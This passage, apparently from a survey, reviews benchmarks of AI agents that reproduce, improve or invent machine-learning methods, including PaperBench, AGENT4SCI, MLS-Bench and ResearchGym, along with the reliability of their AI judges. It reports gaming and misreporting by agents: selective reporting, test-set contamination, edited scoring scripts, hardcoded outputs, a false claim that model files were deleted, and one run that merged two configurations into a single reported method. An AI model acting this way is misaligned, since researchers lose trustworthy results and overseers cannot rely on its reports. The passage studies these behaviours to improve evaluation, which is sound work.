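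These agents were much better than the PaperBench agents of 2025 at getting their experiments to run, and they typically failed at a later stage. On a task about guiding light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for execution but only 42% for validation. A simulation can finish without errors and still model the wrong device if the agent has misplaced an input or chosen the wrong setting. Of the 304 submissions that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, only 53 counted as full reproductions.

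Other submissions failed because they gave the graders no evidence they could trust. Some agents submitted stored results that the workflow should have recomputed, some used information from the test that they should not have had, and some stopped before producing anything to grade.

### What goes wrong without the code

Papers leave out details that affect the result. PaperBench reduces this problem by giving agents clarifications from the papers' authors, so agents would probably do worse with the paper alone. Even when the original code is available, an agent can get the wrong result by rewriting it. In a CORE-Bench task based on a study of drug sensitivity, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code could not install a required package, so it rewrote the analysis, prepared the data differently from the original and got the wrong number. The same model in OpenCode patched the original code and got the right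 one. Across all runs, Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired the code and 68% when they rewrote it. The gap was about the same on the 26 papers where agents had tried both approaches, so it exists not only because agents rewrite the code of harder papers.

Many agents also avoid long experiments. PaperBench allowed each submission's script to run for 12 hours, but the average script finished in 5.5 minutes, which is hardly enough time to train most of the models in a conference paper. In RECLAIM, agents made 48 attempts at papers in the group with the largest computing allowance, up to 96 hours on an H100. They used 6.2% of the allowed time and reproduced one result.

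Agents often stop early. When PaperBench launched, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently did so, claiming to have finished or to have met a problem it couldn't solve. Removing the option to stop early and changing the instructions raised o1's score by 11 points but lowered Claude's from 21.0% to 16.1%. Newer models still stop early, at least in RECLAIM, where failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget. But persistence alone is not enough. In PaperBenchX, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took about 373 turns per task and scored 45%, while Fable 5.1 took 113 and scored 58%.

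The most common agent error in RECLAIM, found in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, even though a reproduction task supplies those numbers and an open question would not. Agents also judge their own success poorly. Nadgir and colleagues asked five GPT agents how confident they were in their CORE-Bench answers. The agents' average confidence was 32%, although 93% of the answers were right. Confidence fell as more commands failed during a run, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

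A scaffold can force some of this checking. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes one that keeps a permanent record of the work and has built-in validation checks, and tests it in twelve runs on four papers. The four papers are a favourable choice, though, because three date from 2016 and 2017 and introduced methods that many people have since implemented in public. The models may therefore have learned the details the papers leave out during training.

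### How far to trust the judge

Grading these submissions is difficult because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, plausible code and a real reproduction can produce the same repository, and only a record of the run distinguishes them. A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one PaperBench submission, so a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, does it instead. For each leaf, the model reads the paper, the requirement and the most relevant files, and decides whether the submission meets that requirement.

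Starace and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on attempts at five papers. They report an F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the judge's passes that the humans also passed and *R* is the share of the humans' passes that the judge also passed. The judge scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing, and cost $66 per paper. It scored 0.94 on result leaves and 0.82 on execution leaves, but only 0.72 on code leaves, where the agents earned nearly all their points.

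Errors of this kind don't average out. If a judge got 17% of all verdicts wrong at random, a submission that deserved a score of 5% would receive about 20% (0.05 × 0.83 + 0.95 × 0.17). The real judge can't be that lenient with poor work, since three models averaged below 5%. But the calculation shows why a difference of a few points between two agents means little if one writes more convincing code.

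RECLAIM's judge, Claude Sonnet 5, has better evidence. It reads the logs, traces each number to the run that produced it, and can recalculate scores from the saved output. Human graders scored 396 of the runs without seeing its verdicts. Measured against their grades, its F1 score for whether an agent had reproduced a result was 0.82. If its errors were split evenly between false positives and false negatives, human graders would have rejected about 13 of the 73 reproductions it confirmed, and it would have missed about as many. The overall success rate would then be roughly right, even though many individual verdicts were wrong.

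PaperBenchX uses GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge, which is also one of the ten models tested and comes from the same company as the winner, GPT-6 Astra. Automatic checks of units, file formats and numerical tolerances limit the judge's discretion, but GPT-6 Astra's lead of less than one point over Fable 5.1 is too small to rely on. The rate of full reproduction is also sensitive to strict grading, since a flawless submission would miss the threshold if the judge wrongly rejected parts worth a tenth of the score. The weakness in validation is a safer finding because it appears in all ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

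## Improving the best published models on scientific benchmarks

In a reproduction task, the agent succeeds by matching the published score. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can beat it. Its testbed, AGENT4SCI (October 2026), has 25 tasks from 20 published benchmarks in 11 sciences. The agent might have to find dead trees in aerial photographs, identify a molecule from its mass spectrum or forecast how much carbon forests will hold. It receives the paper, code and training data for the best published model, along with a working copy of the model. It then has 12 hours and eight Nvidia H200 GPUs to improve the score without human help.

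All four authors belong to Anthropic or its Fellows Program, and two of the four agents they tested run Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 also helped select and prepare the tasks, and by default it ran the final scoring and the audit. There is little room for favouritism in the scores, because each comes from the benchmark's own metric on data the agent never saw. Claude models may find it a little easier to work with code that Claude helped tidy up, although two human reviewers checked every task.

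### A pilot with the original code

Zhong and colleagues first tried the simplest set-up. They gave an agent the papers, code and data for 12 tasks from five benchmarks, exactly as the original researchers had released them, and let it report its own results. On five of the 12 tasks they found severe evaluation gaming, which took four forms:

- Selective reporting: the agent scored its model on a favourable part of the test set and presented this as the main result.
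- Test-set contamination: the agent used test data to choose its model or hyperparameters, for example by looking at the test cases its model got wrong.
- Metric manipulation: the agent edited the scoring script, invented its own evaluation procedure or claimed that the official metric was incorrect.
- Hardcoding: the agent wrote final outputs straight into the code or copied predictions from earlier runs. It could also hide a failure by claiming that someone had accidentally deleted the real model files.

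Some of this may not have been deliberate. Scientific code often lacks a clearly defined metric, a fixed data split or a complete evaluation script, so the agent has to fill the gaps itself, and some ways of filling them raise the score. Human researchers take similar shortcuts. For example, the original CarbonGlobe procedure for forecasting forest carbon uses the test set to decide which version of the model to keep.

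For the main experiment, the team rebuilt each task by hand. They reproduced the published result, fixed the data splits and set aside the test set. They then divided each run into three stages:

1. The agent under test improves the model in a software container that holds training data and, where available, validation data, but no test data.
2. A second agent loads the finished model in a separate container and runs the standard scoring script on the test set.
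3. A third agent reads the logs and the submitted code, looking for gaming or other misconduct.

The auditors flagged no runs. Auditors from three model families (Claude, GPT and Gemini) each reread half of the runs and agreed in every case, and they caught all five known cases from the pilot. But five blatant cases are a small test, and Zhong and colleagues accept that an auditor could miss something subtler, such as a convenient reading of the instructions. The first stage probably explains much of the result, because an agent can't study test data that isn't in its container. The pilot is a better guide for scientists who want to run an agent on an ordinary research repository.

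### Average gains, and the two benchmarks behind them

The score for each benchmark is the relative improvement,

100 · (*s* − *b*) / |*b*|,

where *b* is the reproduced baseline and *s* is the agent's result, with the sign reversed if lower is better. This number depends heavily on the metric. If a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, the relative improvement is 5.6%. If the same benchmark reported the error rate, which falls from 10% to 5%, the improvement would be 50%. An average over 20 benchmarks with different metrics can therefore depend mostly on a few of them.

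The table gives the published averages and three further figures that follow from the results for each benchmark.

| Agent | Mean gain | Median gain | Mean without PFDelta and Mars-Bench | Benchmarks below the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 9.6% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 6.8% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 5 |
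| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 4.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 4 |

Opus's improvements of 64.4% on PFDelta and 46.4% on Mars-Bench make up more than half of its total improvement. Without those two benchmarks, Sonnet comes first. Sonnet also had the best result on nine of the 20 benchmarks, compared with six for Opus.

Luck also affects the main results, which use one run per agent and task. Three more Opus runs on PFDelta gained 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%. Replacing the original 64.4% with the four-run average of 47.9% would lower Opus's mean to 9.6%, level with Sonnet's. Repeated runs on five other benchmarks varied much less. Zhong and colleagues advise against using the averages to rank agents, which seems right, at least for the two Claude models.

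Gemini's average overstates its performance for a different reason. It often finished without saving a testable model, and the team then repeated the whole run. It saved a usable model on the first attempt on 13 of the 20 benchmarks. On TIDMAD, a dark-matter dataset, it needed five attempts but then had the best result of the four agents. A scientist who ran Gemini once would have had no usable model after 12 hours in about a third of cases.

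At least one agent beat the baseline on every benchmark. The best of four agents gained only 1.1% on ProteinGym (predicting the effects of mutations), 1.4% on SR-CACO-2 (sharpening microscope images) and 1.5% on ATAT (classifying astronomical objects that change in brightness). Some reproduced baselines are weaker than the published ones. On ATAT, Opus scored 83.47, which beats the reproduction's 82.79 but not the original paper's 83.50. The best agent's score exceeds the published score on all 20 benchmarks, but the test conditions sometimes differ. For example, the terraced-field benchmark GTPBD became easier because images from five countries were unavailable.

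The team also chose benchmarks on which progress was likely. They started with 497 papers from one conference track and kept ten, then added ten benchmarks from elsewhere. Each baseline had to train within six hours on one GPU and leave meaningful room for improvement. Because of this selection, the success rate of 20 out of 20 can't be generalized to scientific machine learning as a whole.

### PFDelta: training on the test's own measure

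PFDelta comes from Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025), in *PF∆*, and concerns electricity grids. Each connection point in a grid, called a bus, has four quantities: the size and angle of its voltage, and the active and reactive power it feeds in or draws. Two of the four are known at each bus, and the model has to work out the other two. In a correct solution, the power flowing into every bus equals the power flowing out. If a model's answer leaves a mismatch of Δ*p* in active power and Δ*q* in reactive power, the error at that bus is

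√(Δ*p*² + Δ*q*²),

so mismatches of 0.3 and 0.4 give an error of 0.5. The benchmark averages this error, the power balance loss, over all the buses.

The best published model, CANOS-PF, is a neural network trained to copy solutions from a conventional solver, with an extra penalty for answers that violate the power equations. Opus added a squared version of the power balance loss to the training loss, raised the weight on the copying term from 0.1 to 0.3, and changed the learning-rate schedule so that the rate first rises and then falls along a cosine curve. The average error dropped from 0.39 to 0.14.

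The squaring matters because the slope of the square root is undefined when both mismatches are zero, which can disrupt training. The change also uses the physics, because the mismatch can be calculated from the model's answer without knowing the true solution. Zhong and colleagues consider the change a real insight, and Opus found it in only two of the four runs.

Opus's idea was less of a leap than it may appear, because Opus could read the paper. Rivera and colleagues had already tested GraphNeuralSolver, which trains by directly minimising the power mismatch, and CANOS-PF's own penalty is based on a related idea. Opus applied a principle from one model in the paper to another, and it worked well.

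The improved model is still far from accurate by engineering standards. A conventional Newton-Raphson solver reduces the error to about 0.000001 on the cases it can solve, and neural networks are attractive mainly because they are faster. PFDelta's score ignores running time, so an agent could have earned a nearly perfect score by calling the conventional solver, as Zhong and colleagues point out. That would not help a grid operator who needs faster answers.

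### Mars-Bench: a different detector

In Mars-Bench, the agent labels terrain in photographs from Mars rovers and finds cone-shaped hills in images taken from orbit. On the second task, Opus replaced RetinaNet, a detector from 2017, with Faster R-CNN, from 2015. Mean average precision rose from 16.5 to 30.4, a gain of 84%. The benchmark's 46.4% gain is the average of the two tasks, so the gain on terrain must have been about 9%.

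Purohit, Gajera and colleagues (2025), in *Mars-Bench*, had already tested Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, YOLO11 and a fourth detector on the cones, tuning each one. In their most detailed comparison, which kept the pre-trained part of each detector frozen, YOLO11 came first on all the detection tasks. RetinaNet may have come first under one of their other training methods. If it did, switching to Faster R-CNN, which had already done worse than RetinaNet, can't explain the whole gain. Otherwise, AGENT4SCI started from a weaker model than the best published one. Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the Mars-Bench improvement to a stronger backbone, the pre-trained image network inside a larger model.

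Sonnet and Gemini gained 45.2% and 43.9% on Mars-Bench, and three more Opus runs gained between 44% and 48%. The most likely explanation for such large, similar gains by three agents from two companies is that the starting model could be improved in an obvious way.

### What the agents changed

Zhong and colleagues sorted the changes made by Opus, Gemini and Codex into seven categories. Hyperparameter tuning appears in 56% of cases for Opus, 48% for Gemini and 44% for Codex. These seem to be percentages of the 25 tasks, which would be 14, 12 and 11 tasks. Codex also has 24% each for data augmentation, loss design and feature engineering (constructing better inputs for the model). These four shares add up to 116%, so one task can fall into several categories.

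The percentages therefore measure how widely the agents used tuning, not how much time it took or how much it contributed. A version of Opus that could only tune got less than half the usual gain on each of six benchmarks, so tuning doesn't account for all of the improvement. Opus changed the model's architecture on 44% of tasks and Gemini on 32%, mostly by making networks deeper or wider or by swapping in a larger backbone.

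These techniques are familiar, and some take a lot of compute. On CarbonGlobe, Opus gained 14.7% by combining 14 versions of the published forecasting model. Training them took about 49 GPU-hours, compared with 4.5 for the original. Changes that drew on the science behind a task, like the one on PFDelta, were rare for all three agents.

The agents reached these similar solutions in different ways. Opus stayed active for the full 12 hours, reading the results of each round before it launched the next. Codex was active for only about one hour. Early on, it wrote a long script that could run more than a hundred experiments, then waited for the script to finish without analysing anything while it waited. Gemini alternated between the two approaches.

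Zhong and colleagues think that Codex's habit helps explain its low average. This is plausible, since a script written in the first hour can't adapt to unexpected results in the fifth. But Gemini had a higher average than Codex with fewer turns (196 against 328) and fewer tool calls. Because the three agents differ in both model and scaffold, comparing them can't show whether the habit lowered Codex's average.

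### Three weaknesses in the logs

The first weakness is that agents judge novelty poorly. They regularly described standard techniques as creative ideas. Claude Code repeatedly treated the cosine learning-rate schedule as a breakthrough across runs, although it has been routine in neural network training for years. This can affect the result as well as the write-up, since an agent that believes it has already been inventive has less reason to look further.

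Agents also left GPUs idle, either by running experiments one after another that could have run in parallel or by starting jobs that competed for the same processors. An agent can be busy for 12 hours, as Opus was, and still leave much of its hardware unused. This matters much more on some tasks than on others. Eight GPUs for 12 hours provide 96 GPU-hours. The ATAT baseline averages five separate models and takes 22.5 GPU-hours to train, so the budget covers four complete trainings. The same budget allows almost 3,000 runs of a cosmology baseline that takes two minutes. Agents can try ideas on one of the five ATAT models first, but they still get far less feedback on the slow tasks. Three of the four benchmarks whose baselines need the most compute had best gains below 3%, though strong baselines could also explain that.

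The remaining weakness is that agents narrow their search too soon. They produced varied ideas in the early rounds, but once something worked, they tended to spend the rest of the run exhaustively testing variations of it and combining models. An agent might discover in the first hour that a certain activation function helps, then spend the other 11 hours adjusting learning rates and random seeds. *FML-bench* (2025), another test of research agents, reports that agents that explored many directions did better than agents that pursued a few in depth. Written instructions aimed at all three weaknesses roughly doubled the average gains of Opus and Codex.

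### What beating a published result is worth

A gain is more impressive when people had already tried hard to improve the previous best result. Thirteen of the 20 benchmarks appeared in 2025, and most come from papers whose main purpose was to introduce a dataset. Such a paper usually reports results from several existing models for comparison, and the best of these becomes the "published best" until somebody improves on it. ProteinGym, by contrast, dates from 2023 and has a public leaderboard, and the agents started from its top entry, a method called Kermut. Their best gain on ProteinGym was 1.1%, the smallest for any of the 20 benchmarks.

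Untuned hyperparameters don't seem to be the main reason other baselines were easier to beat. The original researchers had tuned ten of the 20 baselines and left the rest at fixed settings. The median best gain was about 10% for the tuned group and 8% for the other. The tuned group includes PFDelta and Mars-Bench, where the agents benefited from changing the loss or the backbone.

The results also don't show that agents are better than scientists at this work, because Zhong and colleagues could not get suitable experts for long enough to make a human comparison. An experienced engineer with 96 GPU-hours and the same instruction might well find a stronger backbone for Mars-Bench in an afternoon. AGENT4SCI also tests each improved model only on its own benchmark's test set, which is drawn from data similar to the validation data. It therefore doesn't check whether an idea holds up elsewhere,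 which Lyu and colleagues require.

The agents worked with unfamiliar code from 11 sciences and usually produced a model that did better on data the agents had never seen. Many research groups have a dataset and a passable model but nobody with the time to improve it, and an overnight run could help them even if it produces no new ideas. The language models in this test are older than some in PaperBenchX, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so current agents may do better.

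*NatureBench* (2026) suggests how much the success rate depends on the choice of targets. It tested agents without web search on 90 tasks from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The strongest of 12 agent configurations clearly beat the published result on 16 tasks (17.8%). The benchmark counts only gains above a set margin (*g* > 0.1), whereas AGENT4SCI's 20 out of 20 includes any gain by any of four agents. Opus achieved a relative improvement of at least 10% on five of AGENT4SCI's 20 benchmarks (25%), which is closer to the *NatureBench* rate, though the two margins may not be the same. The successful agents in *NatureBench* also relied on what they already knew, mostly by recasting a scientific problem as an ordinary prediction task.

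## Inventing a method when the goal and the test are given

A benchmark that tests whether agents can invent methods has to check that an idea works in more than one setting. It also has to rule out gains that teach other researchers nothing, such as improving a terrain detector by giving it a larger backbone. Lyu and colleagues designed MLS-Bench (May 2026) to do both. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas of machine learning, including language models (18 tasks), robotics (12), forecasting (10) and privacy and robustness (8).

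Each task is about one component of a machine-learning system, such as a training objective or a block of a network's architecture. The agent gets the surrounding code and at least three strong human methods, and it has to write a new method that does better.

### Closing the easier routes to a high score

Lyu and colleagues fix the shared training settings, cap the size of the network, and make most of the code read-only so that an agent can't change the scoring. They also switch off web search in the main experiments. An agent may still remember a published method, but the baselines already include the strongest one the team could reproduce.

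The editable region has to be small enough to avoid loopholes but large enough to fit legitimate methods. Lyu and colleagues make it just large enough to hold every established strong method for the problem. They then implement each baseline inside the region and revise the set-up if any baseline falls short of its published performance.

Some experiments are too expensive to run at full size, so the designers shrink them as little as they can and keep the smaller version only if it ranks the baselines in the same order as the published results. Suppose the literature ranks method A above B and B above C. If B comes first in the smaller experiment, the designers reject that version, since a new method might also win there because of the small scale.

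If the code that agents may edit is chosen to suit known methods, the restriction could rule out an unfamiliar one. Lyu and colleagues tested this by letting agents edit more of the code, and the results got worse because agents often changed code unrelated to the task and introduced faults. The restriction therefore doesn't seem to be holding current agents back, although it could limit better ones. Removing the cap on model size did not consistently raise average scores on the vision and reinforcement-learning tasks, but some oversized submissions beat the best human method simply by being larger.

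### From raw results to a score

Every task has at least three test settings, which may be different datasets, environments or model sizes. If a metric has a maximum, as accuracy does, a result *x* scores

((*x* − *x*_worst) / (*x*_max − *x*_worst))^γ,

where *x*_worst is the result of the worst human baseline, *x*_max is the maximum, and γ is chosen so that the best baseline scores exactly 0.5. Take baselines of 60 and 80 and a maximum of 100. The best baseline is already halfway from 60 to 100, so γ is 1. A result of 70 scores 10/40, or 0.25, and a result of 90 scores 0.75. If the best baseline were 90 instead, γ would be about 2.4. A result of 70 would then score only 0.04, and even 95 would score 0.72.

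Some metrics have no maximum, such as the reward in many games. For these, the score follows a curve that approaches 1 but never reaches it. The best baseline again gets 0.5. A result twice as far above the worst baseline as the best baseline is gets 0.8, and one three times as far gets 0.93.

The task score is the geometric mean over the settings, which for three settings is

(*S*₁ · *S*₂ · *S*₃)^(1/3).

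An agent can't make up for a failure in one setting by excelling in another. Suppose a method scores 0.6 in two settings and 0.05 in the third. Its ordinary average is 0.42, but its geometric mean is 0.26, so it loses to a method that scores 0.4 in all three. If the first method had only equalled the worst baseline in the third setting, it would have scored zero for the whole task.

This rule also lowers the scores of human methods. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best human baselines average 42.6 rather than 50, because different methods often win different settings. For example, a baseline that wins two settings and scores 0.3 in the third gets 42.

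### Scores by area

Lyu and colleagues ran five models on all 140 tasks, with up to 20 actions and three tests per task. The table gives the final scores of the best three models.

| Area | Best human baseline | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 43.7 | 35.0 | 43.8 | 34.7 |
| Robotics | 41.7 | 45.6 | 31.9 | 21.1 |
| Vision and generation | 41.3 | 31.2 | 34.4 | 21.4 |
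| Reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 28.2 | 26.9 | 12.4 |
| Systems and efficiency | 45.6 | 41.9 | 38.0 | 22.5 |
| AI for science | 43.3 | 28.2 | 34.4 | 23.1 |
| Optimisation and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
| Classical and adaptive learning | 41.3 | 36.6 | 27.1 | 34.6 |
| Deep learning | 41.3 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.6 |
| Time series | 42.8 | 29.8 | 34.7 | 19.5 |
| Structured and causal reasoning | 47.6 | 39.9 | 25.8 | 28.4 |
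| Trustworthy learning | 45.6 | 27.6 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| Average | 42.6 | 36.0 | 34.9 | 27.8 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 26.3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 23.2, and neither beat the human figure in any area. All three models in the table beat it in optimisation and theory, which includes optimisers, search algorithms and bandit problems. Opus 4.6 also beat it in robotics, and Gemini in deep learning and, by 0.1 points, in language models. Some of these leads could come from very few tasks. Robotics has 12 tasks, so Opus's average lead of 3.9 points is about 47 points in total, which could come from one outstanding result. Using the best of the five models in each area would still give an average of only 39.5.

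The agents were given the code of the best baseline, and resubmitting it unchanged would have earned roughly the human score. Opus's average of 36.0 therefore means that its new methods were on the whole worse than the baseline it started with. The comparison favours the humans in one respect, because each baseline is a method that researchers developed, published and found worth keeping, while an agent had three tests in which to develop its own.

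Further attempts raised all five models' scores by similar amounts, between 6.7 and 8.4 points. Opus rose from 28.1 on its first test to 36.0, and Gemini from 26.5 to 34.9. The better models therefore led mostly because their first proposals were better.

### Different instructions, more search, more reading

Lyu and colleagues gave the models two versions of the instructions, one asking for scientific innovation and the other for engineering optimisation. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both, while the other models did better with the engineering version, especially after several rounds. In this experiment, then, only the weaker models support the paper's general conclusion that agents find tuning easier than invention. Opus's similar scores don't prove that it invents as well as it tunes, because it may have done much the same work under both versions. Experts who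 read the submissions found that it favoured careful tuning even when the instructions asked for a new method.

More search improved scores quickly at first, then very little. Lyu and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to try many independent first proposals, longer runs of trial and error, and OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search that keeps and mutates a population of programs. On the easier tasks, independent proposals and longer runs often raised the best score before it levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, the score levelled off below the best human baseline.

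They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on feedback from its own experiments. In both this training and the evolutionary search, the model received results from only two of the three settings. Its scores in those two held steady or rose, while its score in the hidden setting fell. But in ordinary runs, most models narrowed the performance gap between familiar settings and one the designers marked as different in kind. A few rounds of revision can therefore produce a method that works in new settings, but heavy optimisation against a few visible settings tends to fit the method to those settings.

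Giving agents more to read made little difference. Lyu and colleagues separately tried web search, detailed derivations from the baseline papers, and background from textbooks and theoretical work. The stronger models improved somewhat, but no more than they would have with more attempts and no extra material. All the models already had the baseline code, so the reading may have repeated much of what they could work out themselves.

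The remaining experiment covered five tasks about training language models and let agents split the computing power of two full training runs into smaller tests. The computing power a test uses is measured as *N* · *D*, the number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training text. For the same text, a model with 51 million parameters uses about 15% as much as the full model with 345 million, so the computing power of two full runs is enough for 13 small ones.

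Scores generally fell. GPT-5.4 used little of its budget and was the only model to improve. Opus 4.6 used its budget at an increasing rate, and its score still fell. The agents could have chosen two full runs, as in the normal test, so the extra options didn't rule out a good result. The agents either chose badly among them or drew the wrong conclusions from the small models. Five tasks are too few to rank individual models reliably.

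### What the agents called new

The experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly combined ingredients from the baselines and presented the combination as a new method. Agents rarely proposed new mechanisms, and when they did, they usually gave no reason why the mechanism should work. Li and colleagues found similarly little novelty in their study of long optimisation tasks, where they accepted only three of 252 solutions as new, although those tasks, unlike the ones in MLS-Bench, didn't ask for novelty.

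The models differed in how they fell short. GPT-5.4 proposed the most structurally unusual ideas but overstated their novelty. Gemini made the boldest changes but seldom gave a hypothesis for them. Opus wrote the cleanest code but rarely rewrote an architecture. DeepSeek and Qwen tended to search over hyperparameters and describe the result as a discovery.

Lyu and colleagues also measured how closely each submission resembled the baselines, by comparing short sequences in the code. They then averaged the baselines' scores, weighted by similarity:

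*q* = Σ *sᵢβᵢ* / Σ *sᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is the similarity to baseline *i* and *βᵢ* is that baseline's score. If a submission has a similarity of 0.8 to a baseline that scores 50 and 0.2 to one that scores 10, *q* is 42. Submissions with a higher *q* scored higher. Within individual models, the relation was statistically significant only for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek and Qwen, the three with the lowest averages. Their results depended more on which baseline they had stayed close to. Code that resembles a good method will usually perform well, so the correlation alone doesn't prove copying, but it fits what the experts saw.

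### Published papers with the method removed

Another way to test invention is to take a recent paper, delete its main idea from the code and see whether an agent can find something as good. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) did this with five papers that won distinctions at 2025 conferences. They started with 1,387 candidates, used a language model and filters to cut these to 90, and chose the five by hand. The agent gets the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods the paper compared itself with. It may search the web, but the search blocks pages about the five papers.

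The main agent used GPT-5 and ran three times on each paper, with a limit of 12 hours and $10 per run. The table shows its results on the main part of each task. Failed runs count as zero, so the average in the second row is the score of the one successful run divided by three.

| Task | Measure | Best older method | Withheld method | Agent's best run | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
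| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | accuracy | 86.75 | 88.01 | 80.42 | 30.75 |
| Splitting materials-science text into units | macro-F1 | 84.40 | 85.35 | 41.85 | 13.95 |
| Matching images and text | image-to-text recall | 60.65 | 63.35 | 58.95 | 37.42 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | CPD (A) | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 | 0.329 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | CPD (Z) | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.525 | 0.337 |
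| Replaying experience in reinforcement learning | average return | 3,395 | 4,102 | 1,407 | 580 |

The agent beat the best older method in one of 15 runs, on the time-series task, where the aim is to identify the moments in a recording that led a model to its prediction. The agent explained the margin between classes rather than the output for the predicted class alone, averaged the explanation over noisy copies of the input, and smoothed it over time. Garikaparthi and colleagues regard this as a new method that complements the withheld one.

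The headline figure of an 11.5% improvement over the older method makes the success look more clear-cut than it is. That figure is the average of a 31% gain on the first version of a measure called CPD and an 8% loss on the second. Against the published method, which was withheld, the agent was 27% better on the first version and 13% worse on the second. It beat the published method on average, but a user who cared about the second version would keep the published one.

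Most runs failed earlier than this. The five papers are divided into 39 sub-tasks, and on average the agent produced valid results for 26.5% of them. Its progress usually stopped after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues extended the best run on each paper by 12 hours and $10, which the agents mostly used for retries.

They also tried Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex, with 24 hours and $20. On learning new classes, these reached 98.5% and 97.9% of the withheld method's score, slightly below the 98.8% reached by the older method that came with the code. The team threw out the result of an image-matching run because Claude Code had trained one configuration that worked only from image to text and another that worked only from text to image, then reported the direction that worked in each as a single method.

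Independent runs did not explore a broad range of methods, partly because the agents kept choosing the same ones. In the logs of more than 20 attempts at learning new classes, Garikaparthi and colleagues found the same recipe every time. The agents added small trainable components to the network and penalized changes to weights that mattered for earlier classes. They gave these methods names such as CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, which made them look more different than they were. For the materials-science task, the original researchers had collected thousands of documents and trained a model on them, but the agents always wrote pattern-matching rules.

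Other runs went wrong because the agents monitored their experiments poorly. In one, Claude Code kept waiting for a training program that had crashed, checking its log at least six times over eight hours. It noticed that the log's timestamp was old but decided that the output was probably delayed. A GPT-5 agent with a tool for running jobs in parallel made the opposite mistake when it took empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes.

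### Giving the agent the idea

If agents fail mainly because they lack good ideas, then supplying one should help a lot. Three groups tried this, with mixed results.

Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the GPT-5 agent a short description of each withheld method, without code or settings. None of the five runs with these hints beat the older methods, although the withheld methods had done so when their inventors tested them. On the reinforcement-learning task, the agent described the method correctly, but the generator it built to create artificial experience never produced any. The agent's average return was 71, compared with about 4,100 for the original method.

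Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude from this that carrying out an idea is a bigger obstacle than finding one. But they compare each hinted run with the best of three ordinary runs, a demanding standard for a single attempt. The hinted runs averaged 53% of the withheld method's score, compared with 39% for ordinary runs and 76% for the best ordinary runs. The hint therefore seems to have helped relative to a typical run, mostly on the materials-science task, but one hinted run per paper is too few to be sure.

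*MLRC-Bench*, from April 2025, covers seven research competitions from machine-learning conferences, such as predicting rainfall from satellite data or making a model forget selected training examples. An agent scores 0 if it matches the baseline and 100 if it matches the top human entry. Each agent had eight attempts, and the best one counted. The strongest agent, which used an experimental Gemini model from December 2024, averaged 9.3. Most of that came from the rainfall task, and its average on the other six was 3.7.

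GPT-4o averaged 5.4 on these competitions without help, 3.5 with ideas from human researchers and 7.1 with ideas generated by OpenAI's o1. The human ideas appear to do harm only because the rainfall competition dominates these averages too. Without it, the averages are −1.6, 2.1 and 1.7, and both kinds of idea appear to help. The safest reading is that GPT-4o could not make much use of either kind. A language model also rated how innovative the agents' solutions were, but its ratings were only weakly related to how well the solutions worked.

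*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of hints, with 20 tasks based on research into language models. (Its software platform, ResearchGym, is separate from the other project of that name.) Agents can use servers with eight GPUs each, submit up to four times and see their score. On the scoring scale, the baseline is near 0 and the original researchers' solution is near 80. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with 24.0, followed by GPT-5 with 12.0, GLM-4.5 with 11.9 and Kimi-K2 with 5.4.

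Sonnet 4 did worst on the tasks closest to inventing a method. It scored 13.0 on designing loss functions and 11.6 on designing rewards for reinforcement learning, compared with 30.9 on filtering data. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much error each task tolerates. A dataset with some bad examples is still useful, but a slightly wrong reward can ruin a training run. Impatience also lowered scores. One agent stopped a ten-hour training run to look for something faster, even though it had 21 hours left.

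When Sonnet 4 was given a description of the original solution, its overall average score fell from 24.0 to 13.9. Its score rose from 13.0 to 22.7 on loss design and from 11.6 to 15.1 on reward design, but fell from 22.7 to 1.0 on data augmentation. The agent had previously used simple methods that it could get to work, but with the description it tried to rebuild a more complicated method and often made mistakes in the training or inference scripts. So a good idea can lower an agent's score if it replaces a plan the agent could have carried out.

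### Beating published results with known techniques

When a benchmark leaves the method open and rewards only the score, agents may succeed without inventing new methods. In *AIRS-Bench*, Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks from 17 papers, without starting code, and compared the agents' results with the best published results the researchers could find. Each agent had 24 hours and one H200 GPU per run, with at least ten runs per task. The models, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, were old when the results came out in February 2026.

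At least one run beat the published result on four tasks:

- On judging whether one sentence follows from another, an agent combined two large pre-trained text models and reached 93.1% accuracy. The published result of 90.5% came from fine-tuning one model.
- On rating how similar two sentences are, an agent took a weighted average of three models and scored 0.89, compared with 0.85.
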